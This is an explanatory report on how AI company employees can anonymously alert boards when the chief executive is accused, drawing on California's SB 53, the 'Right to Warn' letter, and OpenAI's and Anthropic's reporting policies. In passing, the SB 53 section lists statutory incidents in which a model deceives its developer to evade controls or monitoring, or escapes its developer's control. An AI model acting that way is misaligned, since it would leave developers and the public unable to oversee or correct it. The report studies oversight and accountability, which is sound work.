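# Internal anonymous reporting to AI company boards when the chief executive is accused

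## Why a report about the chief executive is a special case

Most large companies have staff who receive employees' anonymous reports of suspected wrongdoing. These staff can investigate a report about a colleague or a middle manager, and someone more senior can discipline the person at fault. But only the board of directors is senior to the chief executive. If the chief executive is accused, the staff who would investigate work for the accused, and the directors get most of their information about the company from the person they would have to judge.

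American lawmakers have known about this problem at least since Enron and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting scandals in the early 2000s. It now matters at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because employees there can learn of a danger in a model before anyone outside does.

### The board and the people it appoints

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and a large share of big American companies, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. In practice, boards direct others and rarely run the company from day to day. They appoint a chief executive, approve the largest decisions, review the business at a handful of meetings a year, and replace a chief executive they have lost confidence in. Directors owe the company and its stockholders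 duties of loyalty (putting the company's interests before their own) and care (informing themselves properly before they decide), which the state sets out in *The Delaware Way*.

A board can dismiss a chief executive with little formality. Delaware law leaves the choice of officers to a company's bylaws or its board, and an officer holds the post only until a successor takes over, or until resignation or removal. Unless the company's own documents require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide. On a board of eight, five directors can meet and three of them can carry the vote. But the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without cause, and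 in some companies the chief executive is the shareholder with the most votes.

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempts any company where one person or group holds more than half the votes for the board. Certain ties automatically disqualify a director from counting as independent, such as having worked for the company in the last three years, or having received more than $120,000 from it, beyond directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. The board decides whether any other relationship is material. Because the automatic tests cover only money, employment and family, an old friend of the chief executive can pass them all, and counts as independent if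 the other directors judge the friendship immaterial.

A board's audit committee oversees the accounts and, in most companies, serious complaints. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing standards relating to audit committees* (Rule 10A-3) sets minimum requirements for the committee at companies listed on an American exchange. Every member must be an independent director who takes no consulting fees from the company. The committee must set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. It can also hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, which matters a good deal if the company's usual lawyers take instructions from the accused chief executive.

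This rule does not solve the problem at AI companies, for two reasons. It covers accounting and auditing, not reports about dangerous models. It also binds only listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both developed as private companies. Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Listing would bring it under the rule, although a newly listed company has up to a year to make its audit committee fully independent.

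### How an ordinary complaint travels

An engineer who suspects a manager of inventing expense claims can tell another manager or use the company's hotline. The hotline is a phone or web channel, often run by an outside vendor, where staff can report concerns anonymously. Either way, the report usually goes to a gatekeeper, someone in compliance, legal or human resources who decides where to send it and whether anyone investigates it. The gatekeeper starts with triage, which means sorting the report by category, seriousness and who should handle it. An investigator then collects documents, interviews people and writes up a finding, and a senior manager decides what to do about it. The directors may see only a number in a periodic summary, unless the gatekeeper thinks the case is serious enough to send to them.

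Moberly (2006), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers*, reviewed Enron and the other scandals of the time and found two failures. Few of the employees who knew of wrongdoing spoke up, and when some did, executives typically blocked or filtered the information before it reached the board. The reasons he gives for the filtering are ordinary and don't require anyone to plan a cover-up. Subordinates feel they owe more loyalty to senior management than to the directors, and they worry about their own careers. They also believe the board wants only hard numbers, and assume that everybody already knows and that directors would prefer not to have formal notice.

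Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the source of the audit committee's anonymous channel. The channel was meant to let employees bypass executives and report directly to independent directors. When the SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2003, it explained that the audit committee depends partly on management for its information, that management may lack the incentive to report on itself, and that employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. The SEC left each committee to design its own channel.

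Moberly worried that companies could build channels that looked sound on paper but did nothing, or that a working channel could send directors more complaints than they could handle. To limit the volume, he proposed letting ethics officers or outside firms sort complaints first, provided they report to the board and not to executives. Directors of a large company cannot read every complaint, so someone has to sort them, but if that person answers to the chief executive, the chief executive can again filter what reaches the board.

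### When the accused runs the company

A different report might come from a safety evaluator, who tests an AI company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The evaluator learns that the chief executive had staff remove a failed test from the directors' briefing before a launch, and wants the directors to know about the test without the chief executive finding out who told them.

The board is the obvious recipient for a report about the chief executive, but the chief executive may well sit on it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists seven independent directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and Sam Altman as the eighth member. When Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board, its members included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, his sister Daniela Amodei. At either company, a report sent to "the board" with no further instructions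 would also go to the accused chief executive.

The chief executive also has a large say in what the directors discuss. *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Marchis-Mouren, 2026) reports that the chief executive chaired the board at 42% of S&P 500 companies in 2025, down from 47% in 2020. Among companies in the broader Russell 3000 index that combine the two jobs and give a reason, 44% said that the chief executive is best suited to set the board's agenda. Many boards of this kind appoint a lead independent director, who gives input on agendas and chairs sessions that only independent directors attend. Those sessions are a natural place to discuss the evaluator's report, if it reaches the directors. OpenAI has an independent chair, Bret Taylor, which is better than having only a lead independent director, but an independent chair also works largely from papers that management prepares.

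The chief executive sits at the top of the reporting line for the compliance officer who opens the evaluator's report, the lawyer who advises on it and the human resources manager who might later hear of a complaint about the evaluator's "performance". Even if all three are honest, they have to decide whether to investigate the person who can end their careers, and they can find respectable reasons to wait or to ask the chief executive for an explanation first.

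The law also encourages directors to trust management. Delaware fully protects a director who relies in good faith on information from the company's officers, provided the director reasonably believes the matter falls within the officers' competence. The rule is sensible, since nobody could direct a large company while checking every figure personally. But in the evaluator's case, directors who read the shortened briefing in good faith have done nothing wrong and have no reason to ask for more, because nothing in the briefing shows that a test was deleted. Once the accusation arrives, the quickest way to check it is to ask management, which means asking the accused or people who work for the accused.

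Anonymity protects the reporter less here than in the expenses case. Perhaps a dozen people know both that the model failed the test and that an earlier draft of the briefing included the failure, and the chief executive can probably guess which of them made the report.

The accusation could also be wrong or incomplete. The evaluator has seen a result and a deletion, but the chief executive may know that the test was faulty, that a second run came out clean, or that the directors were told by telephone. An anonymous accuser risks little by being mistaken, and a board that suspended its chief executive over every unsigned message would soon make the company impossible to run. The directors therefore need a way to check the facts without relying on the chief executive, which is harder to set up than a hotline.

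### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees described their own version of the problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 4 June. Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic. The other six were anonymous, including all four who then worked at OpenAI; the remaining two had left the company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

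The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and cannot fix this with special governance structures of their own. Employees were among the few people able to hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company that might be at fault. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

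1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, and no retaliation for such criticism by holding back money or shares that a person has already earned.
2. A "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, with regulators, and with an appropriate independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
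3. A culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

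Under the second principle, the board is one of three recipients of a report, so the others can still act if the directors ignore it. Former employees can also use the process, and the anonymity must be verifiable. The letter doesn't define "verifiable", but the natural reading is that employees can check that the channel hides their identity without relying on the company's assurance. Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should work without anyone having to trust the company to handle a concern properly by itself. His example of a good process sends the report simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the concern is relevant to one, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. His example of a bad process is a telephone line to a single director who can identify the caller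 and keep the matter quiet.

Saunders' good process has a flaw when the chief executive is the accused, because the report goes to every director, including the chief executive. Sending it to the whole board prevents any one director from burying it, but also warns the accused. Copies sent outside the company partly make up for this, since the chief executive cannot make them disappear.

The letter's signatories also wrote that existing law was not enough, because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, made a similar point with an example close to the evaluator's. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without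 breaking any law. The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for some of their staff.

OpenAI replied to the letter by saying that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. This satisfied the second principle only partly, at best. A hotline gives an employee somewhere to report, but OpenAI's reply did not mention any recipient outside the company, and safety leaders employed by the company are in the same position as any other gatekeeper when the report is about their boss. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, continued the argument in *The White House wants AI companies to police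 themselves*, pointing to OpenAI's latest firings as evidence of the danger in leaving oversight to the companies.

### Hear, credit and act

The evaluator's report does its job only if the directors can do three separate things with it.

A report about the chief executive must reach other directors in full and in time for them to act on it, without a gatekeeper softening it or passing it to the chief executive first. Sending it must also be safe enough that the evaluator is willing to do so.

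The directors have to be able to work out whether the report is true and give it the weight it deserves. In this case, they need to get the original test result and the earlier draft of the briefing, and talk to people who can explain both, without depending on the chief executive. A board that can do this can also clear a chief executive who has done nothing wrong.

The directors must also be able to act. Depending on what they find, they might demand the missing result, delay or reverse the launch, hire outside investigators, or dismiss the chief executive. Each step takes votes, and the more drastic ones also require the directors to keep their seats afterwards, despite opposition from a chief executive who may have the support of the staff, the investors or a majority of the shares.

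## What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI companies to offer an anonymous reporting channel. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its transparency chapter, in the Business and Professions Code, makes large developers publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious incidents to the state. The channel requirement is in a much shorter whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

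The Act applies to any frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to run the channel. In its January 2026 paper *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a legal research institute, could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. Any other company above the revenue threshold would qualify once it began a training run above the computing threshold.

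### Who can report, and about what

The channel is for covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
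3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The evaluator who knows about the deleted test is almost certainly a covered employee. Beyond such evaluators, it is unclear who is covered. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Neither reading fits accusations against a chief executive well. The assistant who passed on the order to delete the failed test, or the lawyer who saw the earlier draft, may know more about the chief executive's conduct than any safety researcher, but neither has a clear right to use the channel.

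A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency chapter. Both grounds concern the company, so a report about the chief executive has to describe something that counts as the company's own activity or violation.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime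 without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the report fits one of the two subjects to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation, in a separate subsection, requires "reasonable cause to believe" it, a gap that LawAI points out. An evaluator who honestly suspects a danger but has little evidence can properly use the channel and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them for the report.

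The ban on retaliation also has its own list of recipients: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An independent director doesn't fit the last category because they are not an employee, and a compliance officer may not either, if the job carries no responsibility for safety incidents. A director probably counts as a person with authority over the employee, but a company's lawyers could dispute this because directors act as a board and don't supervise staff individually. It would be strange for a report through the compulsory channel to be unprotected because of who opened it, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Still, the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding directors to the list.

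### The monthly update and the quarterly report to directors

Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. Because that person is anonymous, the company needs a way to reply without knowing a name. After two or three updates that report no progress, the evaluator might turn to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 expressly opens to covered employees. State law requires the Attorney General's office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. Although the provision on the reporting channel requires updates about an investigation, it doesn't order one, set a deadline for one, or specify who should run it.

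The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the most valuable requirement in the chapter for a report about the chief executive, because it covers every report made under the statute, whether or not a gatekeeper thinks it serious, and requires that directors receive the disclosure itself.

Some law firms' summaries describe this requirement more loosely than the statute does, and a company that built its process from them could break the law. Greenberg Traurig wrote in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (National Law Review, 2025) that companies must share "summaries" of the disclosures and responses. The channel provision doesn't use that word, and a summary would let a gatekeeper soften the report. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) described quarterly briefings to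 "officers or directors", where the statute has "officers and directors". The "or" would allow a company to brief its executives and leave out the board.

Quarterly reporting can also be too slow to inform directors before a launch. If the evaluator files a report the day after one quarterly round, the company can wait almost three months before showing it to the directors, and the model may have been on sale for weeks by then. The section does not require companies to move faster when a report is urgent.

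### The exception for an accused officer or director

Under the exception, if a covered employee has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", according to the codified text on FindLaw. Read literally, this means the company does not have to send the report to the accused chief executive, but a general counsel who sends it anyway has not broken this rule.

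There is a decent argument for reading it more strictly. The exception is obviously meant to keep an accusation away from the accused, and the Act's instruction to construe it liberally favours that purpose. The channel must also be a "reasonable internal process", and a process that hands accusations to the accused hardly seems reasonable. A court might well agree. But the evaluator has to decide whether to write the report before a court has ruled, and a later ruling could not undo the disclosure if the chief executive had already read it.

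The exception also depends on what the reporter alleges. If the evaluator writes that a failed test disappeared from the directors' briefing but doesn't accuse anyone, perhaps because the evaluator isn't sure who gave the order, the exception doesn't apply and the company must share the report with the chief executive. *SB 1047*, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, handled this better. It would have sent reports to the officers and directors "whose acts or omissions are not implicated", a test based on whose conduct the report concerns, even if the reporter doesn't name them. SB 1047 would also have made companies keep disclosures and responses for at least seven years, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter sets no retention period. Greenberg Traurig's note describes the SB 53 exception as covering people who are "implicated", which is closer to SB 1047's wording than to SB 53's. Luskin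 (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, keeps to the statute's narrower wording.

Even when the exception works as intended, it keeps the accusation only from the accused. The company must still send it to its other officers, who at most companies include the finance chief, the general counsel and others who report to the chief executive. Any of them could tell the chief executive about it. Luskin notes that the Act requires the internal process to be anonymous but sets no confidentiality rule for it, and LawAI adds that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the reporter. Because so few people know about the deleted test, even a rough description of the report could identify the evaluator.

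Under the exception, a report about the chief executive goes to the usual recipients except the chief executive. If the report accuses every director, no director has to receive it. The statute does not require such reports to go straight to the independent directors or to an audit committee, which is where Sarbanes-Oxley sends accounting complaints at listed companies. It also leaves open who runs the channel. LawAI worries that it could be the in-house legal team, whose duty is to the company, or even an executive who might be the subject of a report.

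### Three accusations tested against the definitions

Whether the evaluator's report meets the definition depends partly on what the failed test measured. Launching the model might be a catastrophic risk, but deleting a test result from a briefing is not one in itself. If the test measured whether the model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and the company is about to release the model without a fix, the evaluator has a good case that the danger is specific and substantial. If the test measured something else, such as whether the model encourages self-harm, the report can't meet the definition, however bad the result was.

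Whether the deletion violates the transparency chapter depends on what else the company has done. The chapter prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and isn't expressly limited to public statements, but a management briefing to the company's own board probably isn't a "statement" by the company in this sense. The evaluator would do better to check two published documents, the transparency report and the company's safety framework. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If that report also omits the failed result, the company may have broken the law. If the framework promises that directors will review test results before a launch, giving them an incomplete set may breach the framework.

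A different chief executive might secretly have staff use an unreleased model to plan and write a campaign against a senator who wants to regulate the company. This could be a serious abuse of power, but it probably isn't a catastrophic risk, since it threatens neither mass casualties nor a billion dollars in property damage. Directing the model to break into the senator's email might not qualify either, because a human would be supervising the attack and the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. LawAI also reads the Act as excluding human-directed attacks, whatever their scale. The secret use might still violate the company's framework if it bypassed controls the company promised there. Otherwise, the Act doesn't require the company to accept the report through its channel.

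That leaves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe the law has been violated and report it to a public authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. Hacking the senator's email would qualify as a violation, and an undeclared campaign contribution might, but a secret campaign that broke no law would not.

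Section 1102.5 protects a report made to the company even when its own boss is at fault. The Court of Appeal had held that a private employee's report directly to the employer committing the violation was not a protected disclosure, as Liu recounts in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in 2023 and also held that the protection applies even if the employer already knows about the violation, according to Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Broadens Whistleblower Protections* (2023). But Section 1102.5 doesn't require a company to provide an anonymous channel or to show anything to its directors.

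SB 53 applies most clearly when a chief executive breaks the company's published safety framework, for example by ordering a launch before the safety review it requires. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so the breach violates the Act whether or not the model is dangerous. A covered employee can report it through the channel, and section 1102.5 protects other employees who report it. For the largest developers, this mostly closes the gap that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified.

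A chief executive can get around this by changing the framework first, because companies write their own frameworks and can amend them. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the chief executive gets the review requirement removed on Monday and launches on Tuesday, the launch may comply with an amended framework that has not yet been published. Directors would still want to know why the rule changed the day before the launch, but the evaluator would have a weaker legal basis for telling them.

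### How the coverage shrank

Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more people. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) described a bill that protected employees and contractors and stopped developers from silencing outside organisations that help them assess catastrophic risk. That version had a higher casualty threshold, more than 100 deaths, but otherwise defined catastrophic risk more broadly. It covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and it included models that "assist in" a cyberattack. Under that wording, the chief executive who used a model to hack a senator would at least have been using a dangerous capability, although the damage would still have had to be enormous.

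Most of the narrowing came in amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025. They removed contractors and limited SB 53's own protections to covered employees. The Assembly committee's analysis attributed the bill's changes to opposition concerns and listed other changes from the same period, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press later investigated the amendments, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the paper that he couldn't recall their details.

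Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies, which had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. LawAI adds that safety staff are often best placed to judge a risk, so reports limited to them should be better informed.

Critics replied that the amendments excluded people who are well placed to notice problems. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that if a developer ignores an outside evaluation firm's warning, SB 53 doesn't protect the firm even when it takes the warning to the developer's own directors, and a confidentiality agreement can forbid it to do so. Individual contractors may have some room to argue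 that they are covered. Greenberg Traurig points to California's broad definitions of "employee", and LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might qualify.

The trade-secrets argument is reasonable for reports to outsiders but weak for an internal channel, since a contractor who tells the company's own directors about a deleted test reveals nothing to a competitor. Volume is a better reason to limit who can use the channel. Directors are supposed to receive every disclosure each quarter, and if thousands of employees and contractors could submit reports, someone would have to start filtering again. But LawAI warns that the fewer people who can use the channel, the more easily the company can work out who made a report.

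Covered employees can report a danger before anyone gets hurt, and they can report a violation of the transparency chapter without showing any danger. The Public Press also reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a mass-casualty event or enormous financial damage, which overstates the restriction. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list determines which jobs the law covers, not what employees in those jobs can report.

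### What happens if there is no working channel

The Act's largest penalty, up to $1 million per violation, is in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only if a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty does not cover failing to run an anonymous channel, because that duty is in the Labor Code. Greenberg Traurig's note mentions the penalty in its discussion of the whistleblower rules, which could lead an employer to think it applies to the channel.

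SB 53's penalty could apply indirectly if a company fails to maintain its anonymous channel. A framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices. If a company describes the channel there and then lets it lapse, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek the penalty. A company that leaves the channel out of its framework avoids that risk.

The Labor Code offers employees a less certain route. A court may award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who succeeds in an action for a violation of section 1107.1, which includes the channel requirement, so the legislature seems to have expected that people could sue over a missing channel. A covered employee can also seek a temporary or preliminary injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and a judge could presumably order the company to set up a channel. But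 the section doesn't clearly create a right to sue for this or set any damages, and Luskin expects litigation over what relief is available. The plaintiff would also have to be a covered employee willing to sue the company, which is a lot to ask of someone who wanted to report anonymously.

Other Labor Code penalties are small. LawAI cites a maximum of $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower protections, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. When the bill was first introduced, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked legislators to clarify whether the penalties in section 1102.5 would apply and to set minimum standards for the internal process. The final text did neither. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, may provide another route, but its default penalty,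 usually $100 per employee per pay period, is also small for a large developer.

SB 53 is considerably better at punishing a company for firing the evaluator or otherwise retaliating than for failing to get the report to the directors. Once an employee shows that protected reporting probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction must consider the chilling effect of retaliation on other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction.

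### Other laws

Few comparable laws give directors a right to see the report. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, leaves existing state law to protect AI staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. The evaluator would qualify more easily in New York than in California, but New York's law doesn't require the company to run an anonymous channel or pass the report to its board.

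Congress has been considering a similar approach. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The protections would cover internal and external reports of a substantial and specific danger, with no 50-person threshold, and the amendment would extend them to contractors. They would help the evaluator after a dismissal, but like New York's law, they wouldn't create a channel to directors.

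The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires internal reporting channels, generally at companies with 50 or more workers. Unlike SB 53, it also requires the company to keep the reporter's identity confidential and to designate an impartial person or department to follow up, a role that an accused chief executive could hardly fill. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in specified fields, lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and doesn't require anyone to tell the board.

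## How AI companies' own policies route a report

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel but lets them choose who opens a report and who investigates it. The companies set out those choices in their own policies, most of which are private. By the end of 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough for an outsider to trace the evaluator's report through the company.

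### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, a much wider group than SB 53's covered employees. They can raise concerns about misconduct with a manager, human resources, legal, security or compliance, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports in writing or by voice. OpenAI first published the policy in October 2024 and revised it on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect.

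OpenAI's compliance team manages the Integrity Line, so a compliance officer opens the evaluator's report. The company says it cannot access metadata that would identify the sender, and the officer can ask the evaluator questions through the line without learning their name. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

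The next step depends on whether Compliance treats the report as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm. One of OpenAI's examples is noncompliance with its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The evaluator's report fits both categories, because someone ordered the removal of a test and the test showed a danger.

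If Compliance treats a report as alleging misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the case to a team. Credible allegations of legal or policy violations usually go to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The conflict check works well if the accused is the head of security, since another team can take the case. But all four teams ultimately work for the chief executive, so an honest check would rule them all out if the chief executive were accused. The policy doesn't name anyone else, such as an outside law firm, to take the case.

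Suppose one of the teams investigates anyway, collects the two drafts of the briefing and concludes that the chief executive ordered the deletion. Under OpenAI's policy, the investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources, and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. A chief executive has no manager, so only the board could fill that role, but the policy doesn't mention the board at this step.

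Earlier in the process, OpenAI "may" notify the directors on its Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. OpenAI (2026) used similar wording when it announced the revised policy, writing that "certain issues may" reach the committee. Reports that accuse the chief executive must be rare, so requiring OpenAI to send all of them to the committee would add little to its workload.

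The route for an AI Safety Concern is less formal. Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right decision-makers are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The review seems to fit the evaluator's complaint that the directors approved a launch without knowing about the failed test. But Compliance might decide that the chief executive, who had all the information, was the right decision-maker for the launch. The review could then end with a finding that the company had made a business decision with "appropriate stakeholder involvement".

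If Compliance isn't satisfied, it may escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Senior leadership includes the accused chief executive, and only the committee is made up of directors.

The evaluator therefore has a practical reason to write the report as an accusation of misconduct, use the word "intentional", and name the company policy that the deletion broke. A cautious report that describes a gap in the launch process without accusing anyone is more likely to get the review. Staff who are unsure who gave the order will tend to write the cautious report.

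SB 53's quarterly reports to directors partly make up for this. OpenAI's published policy mentions the Act only in its information for staff on outside authorities they can contact. OpenAI may have a separate internal procedure for the quarterly reports, but an employee who reads only the policy would not learn about the reports.

OpenAI's promise of confidentiality depends on where the reporter works. In the European Union, it promises that only authorised staff will learn the reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. Elsewhere, it promises to share information only with people who need to know. The European promise is much more useful when perhaps a dozen people could have written the report.

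### Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, first responded in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), which credited Anthropic with being the first large AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since SB 53's requirement for a reporting channel was two weeks from taking effect.

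"Partial" is a fair description, because the policy covers suspected noncompliance with the safety framework, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published. A report that the chief executive was secretly using a model against a senator would probably have to go through one of those unpublished policies, unless the secret use also broke the framework. The evaluator's report is more likely to be covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has the company write risk reports and provides for outside review. If the chief executive kept the failed test out of both a risk report and the directors' briefing, the evaluator could reasonably call that noncompliance.

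Under the December version, the evaluator would file the report through NAVEX, an outside hotline vendor, and it would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. This has an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, because a named officer who understands the framework can see at once why a missing test result matters. But Kaplan is also a senior colleague of the chief executive.

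The December version sent reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan, directly to Anthropic's president instead of to him. This doesn't help with a report about the chief executive, and a report implicating both men would go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has let reporters choose which of several senior leaders receives a report. This helps an evaluator who trusts one of them and suspects another. It helps less when the chief executive is the accused, since each senior leader works closely with him and depends on his goodwill. An anonymous evaluator may also be unable to tell which of them already knew about the deletion.

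The February version also gives the board more than OpenAI's policy does. Anthropic's directors receive quarterly updates, and prompt notice of any material risk that the company has substantiated, meaning that someone has investigated the report and found it at least partly true. But prompt notice comes only after an inquiry, and the senior leader who received the report can decide how quickly that inquiry moves. If the evaluator reports the deleted test a week before the launch and the inquiry takes six weeks, the directors receive that notice five weeks after the launch.

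The quarterly update doesn't depend on a report being substantiated. But unless someone arranges a separate update for the other directors, an accused chief executive hears about the accusation at the same board meeting as they do, or earlier, when the board papers go out.

### What the companies told a survey

The published policies leave much to the discretion of the staff who handle reports. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies to choose among three descriptions of how independent their whistleblowing function is. In the weakest, the function needs management's approval before it investigates. In the strongest, it can start and conduct investigations on its own, "including those involving senior management", and can hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's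 xAI all chose the strongest. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing.

If the answers are accurate, a compliance officer at any of the four companies can open a case on the chief executive without anyone's permission. That power would be valuable, but the published policies neither confirm nor contradict it. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly give its investigators authority over senior management or a budget for outside help, so an officer who claimed that authority in a dispute with the chief executive would have little to cite.

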